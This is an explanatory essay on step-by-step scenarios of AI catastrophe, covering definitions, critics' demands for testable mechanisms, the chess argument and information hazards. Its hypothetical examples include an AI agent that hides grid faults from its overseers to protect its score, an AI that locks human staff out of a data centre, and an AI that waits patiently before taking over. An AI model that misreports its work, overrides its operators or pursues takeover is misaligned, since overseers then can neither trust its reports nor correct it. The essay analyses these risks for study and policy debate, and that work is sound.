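# Step-by-step scenarios of AI catastrophe: what they must specify, why critics ask for them, and what has been peer-reviewed

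## What a step-by-step risk scenario is

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement one sentence long. The people who signed it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. (Some later accounts get the year wrong. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is one case: Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article for Scientific American, dates the statement to 2024.)

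The statement names an outcome, extinction, but deliberately gives no mechanism. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of mechanisms that included bioweapons. A step-by-step scenario goes further than such a list by describing, event by event, how an AI system could lead to a disaster.

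A step-by-step risk scenario is an account of how one outcome comes about, told as an ordered series of events from a stated starting point. The outcome it claims to reach is called its endpoint. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing in safety engineering terms, as a logically ordered chain from one hazard (a source of possible harm) to one concrete harm.

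1. A company that runs a continent's power grid hands the hour-by-hour control to an AI agent, and scores the agent on how rarely the supply stops.
2. The agent does better than the control room did. Over five years the company lets most of its control-room engineers go.
3. Whenever the remaining engineers step in to make a repair, the supply stops for a while and the agent's score drops. The agent starts to leave faults out of its reports.
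4. In a long heat wave, equipment with unreported faults fails in many places in the same week. Automatic cut-offs save some of it, but too few engineers remain to run the rest by hand.
5. Large parts of the grid stay down for months while factories build replacements.
6. Water, refrigeration and fuel supplies give out, and several million people die.

This may well be a bad scenario. An engineer might object that no company would dismiss so many staff, or that the cut-offs would save nearly everything. Those objections are useful, and the numbered steps make it clear which part of the scenario each one disputes. The cut-offs and the engineers are barriers, meaning things that could stop the chain at a given step. The example is also a conditional scenario, because it describes what would follow if an AI agent were good enough for a company to trust with a grid.

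The scenario follows a pathway, a causal chain in which each step makes the next possible. Here, people hand a vital system to an AI agent, lose the ability to run it themselves, and learn about a hidden fault too late. The same pathway could produce a different scenario, with a water network or a payments system in place of the grid. So showing that the heat wave in step 4 is unrealistic would discredit this scenario but not the pathway.

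A risk model is broader than either, being a structured account of how a hazard could become harm, with or without numbers. Usage varies a good deal. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "risk modelling" for work that both lays out the scenario and estimates its likelihood and severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) puts detailed step-by-step scenarios first and uses them to help estimate probabilities. It follows the practice in nuclear power and aviation, where analysts draw event trees, which run forward from an initiating event to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it.

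### Four things that look like scenarios

People often answer a request for a scenario with something else. Usually the something else is worth having, but it does a different job.

The general argument, applied to the grid, is that more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI agent that runs a grid will try to keep control of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cautiously states that seeking power might in some cases be a rational means to an AI system's ends. It also includes short illustrative stories, so a single work can contain both forms. The argument could be sound even if every story written to illustrate it is false, because each story adds details that could be wrong. Refuting step 3 of the grid example therefore doesn't refute the argument. A story could also be coherent without showing that AI systems seek power in general.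 Critics who ask for scenarios mostly want an explanation of how a specific event, such as a blackout, would happen, which the general argument doesn't provide.

An example of a probability estimate is "There is a 3 per cent chance that AI causes a blackout that kills millions before 2050." This figure is invented, but people in the field exchange similar ones under the name p(doom), shorthand for the chance that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. That seems right for a bare number, because two people who both say 10 per cent may be imagining completely different events, such as a blackout and an engineered plague, and neither has given a step that anyone could check. Touzet and colleagues, who favour putting numbers on AI risk, say the scenario has to come first because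 an analyst needs a coherent account of how a harm occurs before estimating how likely it is. They cite a 1981 definition of risk by the engineers Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, which has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. A bare p(doom) gives the second part and only a rough idea of the third.

Adding a date turns a scenario into a forecast. For example, "By the end of 2034 an AI-run grid will have failed for more than a month" is a claim that anyone can check once 2034 is over. Climate scientists have distinguished scenarios from forecasts for decades. IPCC (2007), an assessment by the United Nations' panel on climate change, uses "forecast" only for outcomes that the forecasters consider most likely, and treats scenarios as alternative pictures of the future with no likelihoods attached. According to the IPCC's *Glossary S*, scenarios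 are useful because they help people see the implications of developments and of their own actions. Risk engineers use the word slightly differently, since they assign likelihoods to scenarios after building them. In both fields, a likelihood or a date is an extra claim added to the causal chain. If no such grid failure has happened by the end of 2034, the forecast was wrong, but the six steps might be as plausible or implausible as they were before.

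The term "threat model" causes the most confusion because it has at least two meanings. In computer security, a threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what means and against which defences. A threat model for the grid might describe a criminal group that obtains a capable AI model and uses it to extort money from the grid company, whose defences are its network monitoring and its ability to cut outside connections. An analyst who looked only for attackers would miss the six-step scenario, because nobody in it wants a blackout, including (as far as the story goes) the AI agent.

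Some authors avoid the term "threat modelling". The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a European Union document for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, uses "risk modelling" instead because the other term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also avoids it, because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. AI companies do use the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which defines threat modelling as working out how different threat actors could use advanced AI to produce catastrophic outcomes. According to that policy, its threat scenarios cover only "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", because the whole pathway involves so much besides the AI model. A company can sensibly test its model against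 that part, although that part alone is not a complete scenario.

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, use "threat model" in another sense, which does not require an attacker. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. In the grid example, the development model would explain why the company's training methods produce an agent that hides faults, and the risk model would cover everything afterwards. Shah works on alignment and thinks these models matter, but the slides also include the claim that the field did not yet have compelling examples of them.

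### The ladder of outcomes

The grid scenario ends with several million deaths, which is far short of extinction. Writers on AI risk often conflate the two, so it helps to list the possible endpoints in order of severity.

| Endpoint | What it means | What the grid example would still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Very large harm, for example millions of deaths | Nothing more; step 6 ends here |
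| Civilizational collapse | Government, trade and the supply of food and power break down across most of the world | Why other continents fail too, and why no outside help arrives |
| Disempowerment | Humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future, though people may survive | Why people cannot take back control of the grid, or of anything else that matters |
| Extinction | No humans are left | What kills people who never depended on the grid, and why no group of survivors recovers |

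The order roughly ranks outcomes by how much is lost, and events need not follow it step by step. People could lose control of their future without any mass death, and a plague could in principle kill everyone while humans were still in charge. "Existential catastrophe" means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so it doesn't match a single level of the ranking. It covers extinction, a collapse with no recovery and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a permanent dystopia. Even a terrible collapse would not count if people recovered from it after two centuries.

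Definitions vary even for catastrophe, the lowest level of harm. Chin sets catastrophic risk at several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global order. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, collects other thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage in one case, and the deaths of a tenth of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) in another. Judged by its death toll, the grid scenario is a catastrophe by Chin's definition but may not meet either of the other thresholds. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether AI could cause "a catastrophe" while agreeing about what could actually happen.

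The more serious trouble comes from treating evidence for a low rung as evidence for a high one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask three separate questions about any extinction risk: how it starts to cause damage, how it reaches the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone. A different defence stands in the way each time. People can prevent the start, they can respond before the damage spreads across the world, and humanity may be resilient enough to survive even if the damage does spread. As a formula:

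P(extinction) = P(damage starts) × P(it goes global, if it starts) × P(it reaches everyone, if it goes global)

Suppose a run of AI-caused blackouts convinces everyone that the first factor is 0.2 and not 0.1. That doubles the product. But the blackouts provide no evidence about whether the last factor is one in two or one in a million, and the probability of extinction depends mostly on that factor.

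A catastrophe could kill most of humanity without causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, chiefly because smoke in the upper atmosphere would ruin harvests. Other modellers expect much less smoke. Even given the higher estimate, he concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors badly placed to meet the next threat. Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

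The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats of this kind, thinks one step in a scenario can bring about the next. Its reply to RAND's research, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that once people have lost control to an AI system they will probably never regain it, and the system then has billions of years to carry out whatever plan it has. Survivors on remote islands could keep a plague from causing extinction, but they would be much less of an obstacle to a system with that much time. This argument addresses the last factor in the formula, as any argument for extinction must, but it still needs a reason for everyone to die. Vermeer lists an objective to cause extinction among the things an AI system would need. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a route without one, in which a system remakes the Earth's environment for some other purpose and is indifferent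 to whether humans survive. A key disagreement between them is whether extinction requires intent, and evidence from blackouts would not settle it.

### Where scenarios appear, and what referees check

Scenarios and arguments about them turn up in very different kinds of publication. A journal article has passed peer review: an editor sent it to independent experts, called referees, who criticised it, and the editor accepted it, usually after changes. This can be slow. The journal received ÓhÉigeartaigh's review in January 2024 and accepted it in February 2025. In computer science much of the important work comes out as refereed conference papers, which also go to independent experts but on a fixed timetable, often with a single round of comments. (Small workshops attached to conferences tend to review more lightly.)

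A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, or without it. Chin's paper and the one by Touzet and colleagues are preprints, as is much of what people read and cite about AI risk. Research institutes such as RAND publish their own reports. Some institutes have these reviewed carefully, but the institute that publishes the report also picks the reviewers. Forum posts, such as the copy of the Observatory's reply on the discussion site LessWrong, need nobody's approval, though readers may criticize them in detail in the comments within hours.

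None of these labels shows whether a scenario is right. Referees typically check whether the conclusions follow from the premises, whether the methods suit the question and whether the paper deals with earlier work. They rarely repeat an experiment or look up every citation, and they cannot certify that a future event will happen. Scenarios are harder to review than most papers because their steps span many fields. A proper review of the grid example would need experts in AI training, in power engineering and in what happens to a city without water. A journal that sends a paper to two or three referees may not cover all three fields.

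Peer review also covers only what the paper itself contains. ÓhÉigeartaigh's refereed article mentions three plausible pathways from AI to global catastrophe, but it gives each only a few lines, which is appropriate for a review of every major extinction risk. For the pathways themselves, he cites the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a preprint.

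## Who asks for such scenarios, why, and what is said in reply

Soon after the one-sentence statement appeared, Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected to it in a 2023 article for The Conversation. He wrote that a warning of extinction was bound to alarm people, so its signatories ought to specify the risk and how it could come about. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories kept the statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. A longer text would probably have lost signatures.

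The same year, on the podcast EconTalk, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked for something more formal. He said that people who worry about climate change or epidemics can point to models, and that anyone can inspect the assumptions and check the models against data. He had not found one such model in roughly 20 years of serious discussion about extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He invited people worried about AGI to show their models, and complained that they instead wrote very long online essays that pile up arguments and raise anxiety.

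Some replied to Cowen that models did exist, citing several forecasts of AI progress and automation. Most of those forecasts describe how fast AI could transform the economy but don't go as far as describing deaths. Others thought Cowen's standard would rule out true warnings along with false ones. For example, ten million years ago, nobody could have tested a model against data to show that the descendants of apes would threaten the descendants of ground sloths on another continent. This objection seems fair about data, but people who give warnings should still state their assumptions.

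By 2025, Chin, who works on these risks, had made a similar complaint. Chin writes that people mostly describe extinction from AI in vague and a priori terms, and that the discussion notably lacks concrete, step-by-step processes leading from today's capabilities to a catastrophic threat. Chin doesn't claim that no such process could exist, and goes on to sketch pathways for six kinds of risk.

### The argument of September 2026

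The demand reached a much larger public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

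Neither post explained how AI would end humanity. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes Coxon as saying that he needs to "work on" communicating this, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In an interview relayed by Gizmodo, he spoke admiringly of "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", two long narratives about the future of AI, and said that he might write independent commentary of the same sort.

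Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the missing detail disqualifies the claim as science. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, she says that scientific claims need falsifiability, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The same report compares the warnings with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. Reporters can ask whether his company has a vehicle that would go there, or a lander. (It has neither.)

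Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, already thought in 2023 that the existential threat might be exaggerated, though he called for caution about the technology (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, are superintelligent (far more capable than any person), and cannot be unplugged. He argues that someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the complete annihilation of the species, and says he has never seen anyone do so with nuance. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing.

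Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, disputes an earlier part of the story. He says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. He describes AI companies as getting around this by claiming that their models will work it out, with each version programming a better one. He calls that idea a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction gravely without engaging with the technical details.

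In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published on 7 October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed at how little people have questioned where the claims come from, given that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing and has little to do with the probabilities. A detailed scenario from an AI company might at least partly satisfy Khlaaf or Marcus, but it probably wouldn't change Ball's view.

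Journalists now commonly ask this question too. Steinberg put it to Google's chatbot Gemini in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a column for the Chicago Sun-Times. The reply listed four categories of risk and included a statement that an AI system might neutralize people who got in its way. "Again, how?" Steinberg asked. He had asked for a sequence of events but got general categories, which most human experts also give reporters.

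### What the critics want the detail for

Khlaaf asks for such scenarios because they can be tested. The bare claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years is hard to test, because the only way to refute it is to wait, and if it's true nobody will survive to confirm it. The steps of a scenario can be tested much sooner. For example, if one step is that AI agents hide faults from their overseers when honest reports lower their scores, researchers can set up that situation now and watch what the agents do. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants such scenarios for lawmaking. He tells CNN that hand-waving is fine in a casual conversation, but that policy and legislation need a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

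A sequence of steps also shows where people disagree. Marcus and Newport both reject the forecast of extinction, but they object to different steps. Newport does not accept the step in which superintelligence is built. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but does not accept a much later step, in which the machines kill every human. Evidence about how fast AI systems are improving should therefore matter a lot to Newport's objection and hardly at all to Marcus's.

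Specialists can only check claims that fall in their own field. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that arguments about extinction depend on facts from subjects other than AI, such as whether anyone could engineer a virus that kills everyone or how a nuclear war would go. As far as he knows, AI safety workers have not established those facts. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who works on nuclear risk, tells CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Marcus treats Coxon as a good witness to what people inside AI companies believe, but a much weaker one on matters outside Coxon's expertise.

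The same check applies to critics' claims. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative American outlet, argues that hackers could not cause mass deaths through critical infrastructure because most of it has no physical connection to the internet. Khlaaf makes a narrower claim, that nuclear facilities are physically disconnected and that this limits the ways AI agents could reach the controls. Reassurance depends on factual claims about equipment as much as alarm does, and an engineer who works on power grids or water systems could say how far the broader claim holds.

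Chin's main purpose is choosing countermeasures. Someone who knows the stages of a pathway can look for a measure that interrupts each one, whereas someone who knows only the category has to fall back on broad measures. Benthall puts a simple formula under the same thought:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Exposure is what people stand to lose, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to the hazard. Benthall complains that public warnings name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to act on. If the catastrophe would come from an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and the obvious remedies include stronger public health institutions and legal liability for people who create dangerous pathogens. Those would help whether or not the designer had used AI. He allows that AI might make such a virus arrive sooner, but he gives little weight to how much sooner, which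 matters quite a lot. AI would be a minor part of the problem if it brought the virus forward by two years, but if it did so by fifty, slowing AI down would be one of the most useful ways to address the threat.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes the danger more narrowly and so proposes a narrower remedy. He thinks Hubinger is talking about a particular kind of agent, an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Most such agents are harmless. The ones that worry him have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on the actions they may take, and days to run without supervision. His remedy is to stop developing this type, which he believes would cost the companies almost no revenue. Benthall likes the precision but thinks Newport still needs to specify how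 long a run and how dangerous a tool he means. A larger problem is that Hubinger's post was about superintelligence, which Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning, so Newport's remedy may be sensible but address a different danger.

Critics also ask for scenarios for the sake of public accountability, a reason that has less to do with science. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, describes the latest warning as one more post that leaves the public anxious, and says that Coxon fails to answer the essential question of what people are supposed to do about it. Axios offers the analogy of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would want to know which part fails and who decided to build the aircraft anyway. Suspicion about motives strengthens the demand. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,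 a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, tells Gulf News that the extinction arguments are "sci-fi" and that they help AI companies recruit. Marcus says that the warnings bring in investors. Outsiders could judge a stated mechanism on its merits, regardless of who benefits from the warning, but if they are given only a probability, they have to decide whom to trust.

### The chess argument

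Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long used chess to explain how someone could be confident about an ending without knowing the steps. Soares, the institute's president, takes the same line in the CNN report, which says that to him the details are beside the point. As an argument it runs:

1. When one chess player is far stronger than the other, an onlooker can predict who will win without predicting the moves.
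2. A superintelligent AI would be far better than people at getting what it wants in the world.
3. What it wants would be incompatible with human survival.
4. So people can predict that they would lose, without knowing how.

The claim about chess is correct, and it even explains why the moves are hard to foresee. An onlooker who could predict every move of a champion would have to play as well as the champion. But it's worth looking at where the confidence comes from. Chess players have ratings, and under the standard Elo system a player who is d points ahead has an expected score per game of

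E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula deserves trust because players earn their ratings in a great many games under fixed rules. Humanity and superintelligent AI have not played any.

Critics can also object that chess players start with equal armies. With enough pieces removed, even the best engine loses to a competent amateur. An AI system starts with no laboratory, factory or power supply of its own, and Xing argues that existing laws and supply chain controls do a great deal to stop people from making weapons whose designs are already public. Soares denies that the handicap would be decisive. He is worried about "the sort of AI that can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could overcome this handicap,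 and chess can't settle that because chess players don't have to build their own pieces.

So the argument is an answer to someone who insists on the exact moves. Khlaaf's demand for testability still applies to the claims about how wide the gap in ability would be, what the AI would want and how much a bad starting position would matter. People who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as Soares does, don't need to know the moves. But the analogy is no help to anyone trying to protect a laboratory or a power grid, who has reason to study likely attacks just as a chess player who expects to lose still studies the opponent's likely openings.

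### Other routes remain

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries that specifics distract people. In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* he imagines a man who doubts that the CIA could kill him. When told that an agent could shoot him, the man decides to wear a bulletproof vest and declares himself safe, and the conversation turns to vests. Alexander argues that a much more capable AI would have several ways to kill people, so ruling out one leaves the others open, and that people have to stop every attempt, while the AI "only has to win once". He concludes that refuting any particular scenario should give little comfort.

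He then gives specifics and acknowledges their problems. An AI system that did not care about its own survival could release a biological weapon, but it would soon shut down with nobody left to run the power stations, and he thinks few goals would make that acceptable to it. Self-replicating molecular machines could keep the electricity on, but they may be physically impossible. The remaining possibility is that the AI behaves well and waits while people deploy it everywhere. Within some years or decades, robots do most of the work in factories and armies, and the AI could then kill people in any number of ways. He has doubts about this too, such as whether people could bargain with some AI systems against others, or threaten to destroy the data centres in retaliation.

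One answer is that the routes overlap. In each, an AI system must have a goal that isn't constrained by concern for human survival, avoid alarming people so much that they shut it down, and get access to laboratories, factories or weapons. A barrier at any of those points would obstruct several routes, which is a good reason to write the routes out. The remark about winning once also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the AI little worse off. If people caught one attempt and responded by removing AI from the armed forces, the next attempt would be harder. Alexander would presumably reply that his scheme has to hold for centuries, which is a long time for people to stay careful.

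In Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, the technology consultant David Linthicum says that to cause a disaster on that scale, an AI would need control over something like critical infrastructure, weapons, supply chains or biological systems, and the ability to act without human intervention. He calls this possible in theory but unrealistic today unless people make many bad decisions. In Alexander's story of a patient AI, people eagerly make such decisions over many years, so he and Linthicum disagree more about how people will behave than about what a catastrophe would require.

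Alexander's argument is a serious objection to anyone who refutes one scenario and declares that the danger has passed. It is much less useful to a specialist who wants to check one part of a scenario, because each route has to work on its own, and combining three flawed routes doesn't produce a sound one. His scenario of an AI that waits comes closest to meeting the request. It includes steps that people could observe and refuse, such as handing an army over to robots, so it is more useful than his general argument to someone choosing countermeasures.

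### The price of detail

Another reply is that writers could supply more detail, but doing so would mislead people. Each added event is one more thing that might not happen, so a detailed scenario can't be more probable than its outline. Yet readers tend to find the detailed version easier to believe. If both claims are true, asking for detail encourages scenarios that are more persuasive but less likely to be right.

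*Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare.com, relays a Daily Mail feature whose author consulted experts and also asked several AI platforms to describe an AI apocalypse minute by minute. In the resulting scenario, warning lights flicker in a data centre on the American east coast while Europe sleeps. An AI system that has to protect data and keep services running locks out the human staff so that they won't slow down a repair. An engineer could comment on that mechanism. The lights and the sleeping continent add atmosphere, but no expert could check whether they matter.

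The critics' best answer is that they want details that explain how the catastrophe happens and can be checked. In the earlier grid example, the claim that the company dismisses most of its control-room engineers is useful because it explains why a barrier fails and an engineer can dispute it. The colour of the control room would also be a detail, but it would not explain the failure. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, argued that a theory which rules out more is both less probable and easier to test. On that view, a detailed scenario is less probable because it makes claims that can be checked. The reply is still a sound warning to readers and editors not to find a scenario more credible because of details that only add colour. But it does not justify giving no mechanism at all, since a vague claim stays more probable partly because so few observations could count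 against it.

### When detail could help attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, because the information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Applied to scenarios, the reasoning is:

1. A scenario of deliberate mass killing will convince specialists only if it shows how someone could get past the existing barriers.
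2. The same information would help a person who wanted to carry it out.
3. Nobody can take the information back after publication.
4. So people who know the most convincing scenarios of this kind should not publish them.

The worry that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm is real. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal on a mosquito-borne virus because such work could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

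Xing's remarks offer a possible answer. He says that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet the world is not full of chemical weapons, because regulation and law enforcement control the materials. If the physical steps are the hard part, a written scenario is of little use to someone trying to carry it out. But this shows only that published designs have done limited harm while the controls were working, and a really convincing scenario might explain how to defeat those controls.

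Most of what critics ask for isn't dangerous to publish. Marcus wants to know how an attack could reach every last person, and a writer can discuss that in terms of distance, isolation and the human response without explaining how to make a weapon. Many pathways, including the grid example, involve no attacker whom the details could help. Where a step is sensitive, specialists can review it in confidence, which meets the demand for expert checking. Confidential review weakens public accountability, though, because outsiders can't tell whether a withheld scenario exists. A company that says "we know how this could happen but can't tell you" asks for a good deal of trust, particularly from readers who share Ball's suspicions. Coxon, in any case, said that scenarios are hard to convey, not that they are too dangerous to publish.

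### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Early in 2023, before the EconTalk interview, Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He added that destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. He considered every possible future, including extinction, a distant possibility, and thought people should go ahead with AI.

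Alexander responds in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, whose title refers to the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He argues that total uncertainty about an outcome is no evidence that the outcome is harmless, and that lacking a detailed scenario is a form of uncertainty, so the lack of a scenario is no evidence of safety. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it was going to do would not be a sensible reason to relax.

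He considers three ways of rescuing Cowen's conclusion:

- Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate (how often such a thing has happened before) is close to zero. Alexander answers that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species arose and its predecessor disappeared, which gives a rate close to 100 per cent. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
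- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1 per cent. This assumes that all the futures on the list are equally specific and equally likely. The aliens might want to study people, or their religion might require them to hand out gingerbread, and those two don't deserve the same share.
- Nobody has proved the danger, so the estimate should be zero. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he writes, people took a lack of studies on spread between humans as a sign that it wasn't happening, and they were wrong.

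All three answers hold up. Alexander then says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with what he has just said about gingerbread. "The aliens will study us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will kill us" can't each have a 50 per cent chance if only one of them can happen. He doesn't apply the rule to AI (his own estimate of extinction was 33 per cent), but a reader who did would make Cowen's mistake in the opposite direction.

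The lack of a convincing scenario can still be evidence against the danger, depending on how likely people were to have found one by now if the danger were real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that AI will cause extinction. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody would have produced a convincing scenario by 2026 if it will, and a 90 per cent chance if it won't. On learning that nobody has, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by 50/90, which lowers the probability to about 6 per cent. Someone who accepts the chess argument would say that human beings were never likely to find the winning moves, put both chances at around 90 per cent, and hardly change her mind. But then she can't treat the failure to find scenarios as a reason for worry either.

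Few of these critics commit the fallacy. Khlaaf and Xing say what a claim needs before science or law can use it, and Newport and Marcus give separate reasons for doubt, so replies to them should address those points. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, comes closest to answering Alexander's argument directly. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan says he can't categorically rule out extinction by AI, but would rank it with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, which people don't go around worrying about because the probability appears to be fairly low. Alexander's analogy also involves aliens, but in his the ship has already been seen through a telescope. Neither analogy can establish whether today's AI systems are like an early sighting of such a ship.

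## What a scenario has to specify

A writer who wants to give the critics what they ask for needs to answer nine questions. Later answers depend on earlier ones, so taking the questions roughly in this order saves work.

1. What is the endpoint, and how long does it take to get there?
2. Where does the scenario start, and what does it assume about future AI?
3. What can the AI system do, what is it aiming at and what does it have access to?
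4. Which people and organisations take part, and what does each of them want?
5. What are the steps, and what makes each one possible?
6. Which barrier stands in the way of each step, and why does it fail?
7. How do people respond once they notice that something is wrong?
8. What money, energy, equipment and labour do the steps need?
9. What observation would count against each step?

The grid example answers some of these well and others hardly at all, so it makes a convenient test case.

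### Endpoint and time span

The writer has to choose one endpoint and describe it precisely enough that a reader could tell whether it had happened. AI companies choose very different ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. A scenario could reach any of these endpoints and still fall far short of extinction.

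A claim of permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment covers all later time, so the writer has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) points out that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't show that it never will. Extinction scenarios have a version of this problem too, because a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. The writer has to say why nobody finds a remedy while people are still alive.

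The time span determines which barriers matter. Governments would have little time to respond to a plague that kills within weeks, whereas several generations could notice a loss of control that takes a century. If the writer leaves the time span open, the story can be fast when the AI needs surprise and slow when it needs time to build factories, even though no real sequence of events could be both.

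### The starting point, and conditional threat models

A scenario that starts from today has to explain how today's AI systems develop into the one it describes. Newport objects to this part because, he says, nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. A writer can answer that objection, or can assume that the machine exists and ask what would follow.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales distinguishes conditional from unconditional threat models, using "threat model" as alignment researchers do, without requiring an attacker. Because nobody knows what the future will look like, someone writing a threat model can either argue that certain claims about it are plausible or simply assume that they are true. A conditional threat model assesses the risk of catastrophe if the assumed claims hold. An unconditional one includes the argument for the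 claims themselves.

Bales takes the conditional route and states three main assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many people, governments and companies continue to share power, and no single actor becomes strong enough to ignore united opposition from everyone else.
- AI speeds up social and technological change, but people can still keep up with it, at least if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile.
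- AI agents become common, but none of them has a limitless goal that it pursues by radically unexpected means, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world in order to make more paperclips.

He also assumes that AI quickly becomes more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. He then asks whether several harms, such as disinformation, easier access to weapons and growing inequality, could combine into an existential catastrophe. These assumptions exclude most of what people find far-fetched in AI takeover stories, so a reader who dismisses those stories still has to address his argument. Marcus, by contrast, grants superintelligent machines that want to take over and asks for the rest of the scenario.

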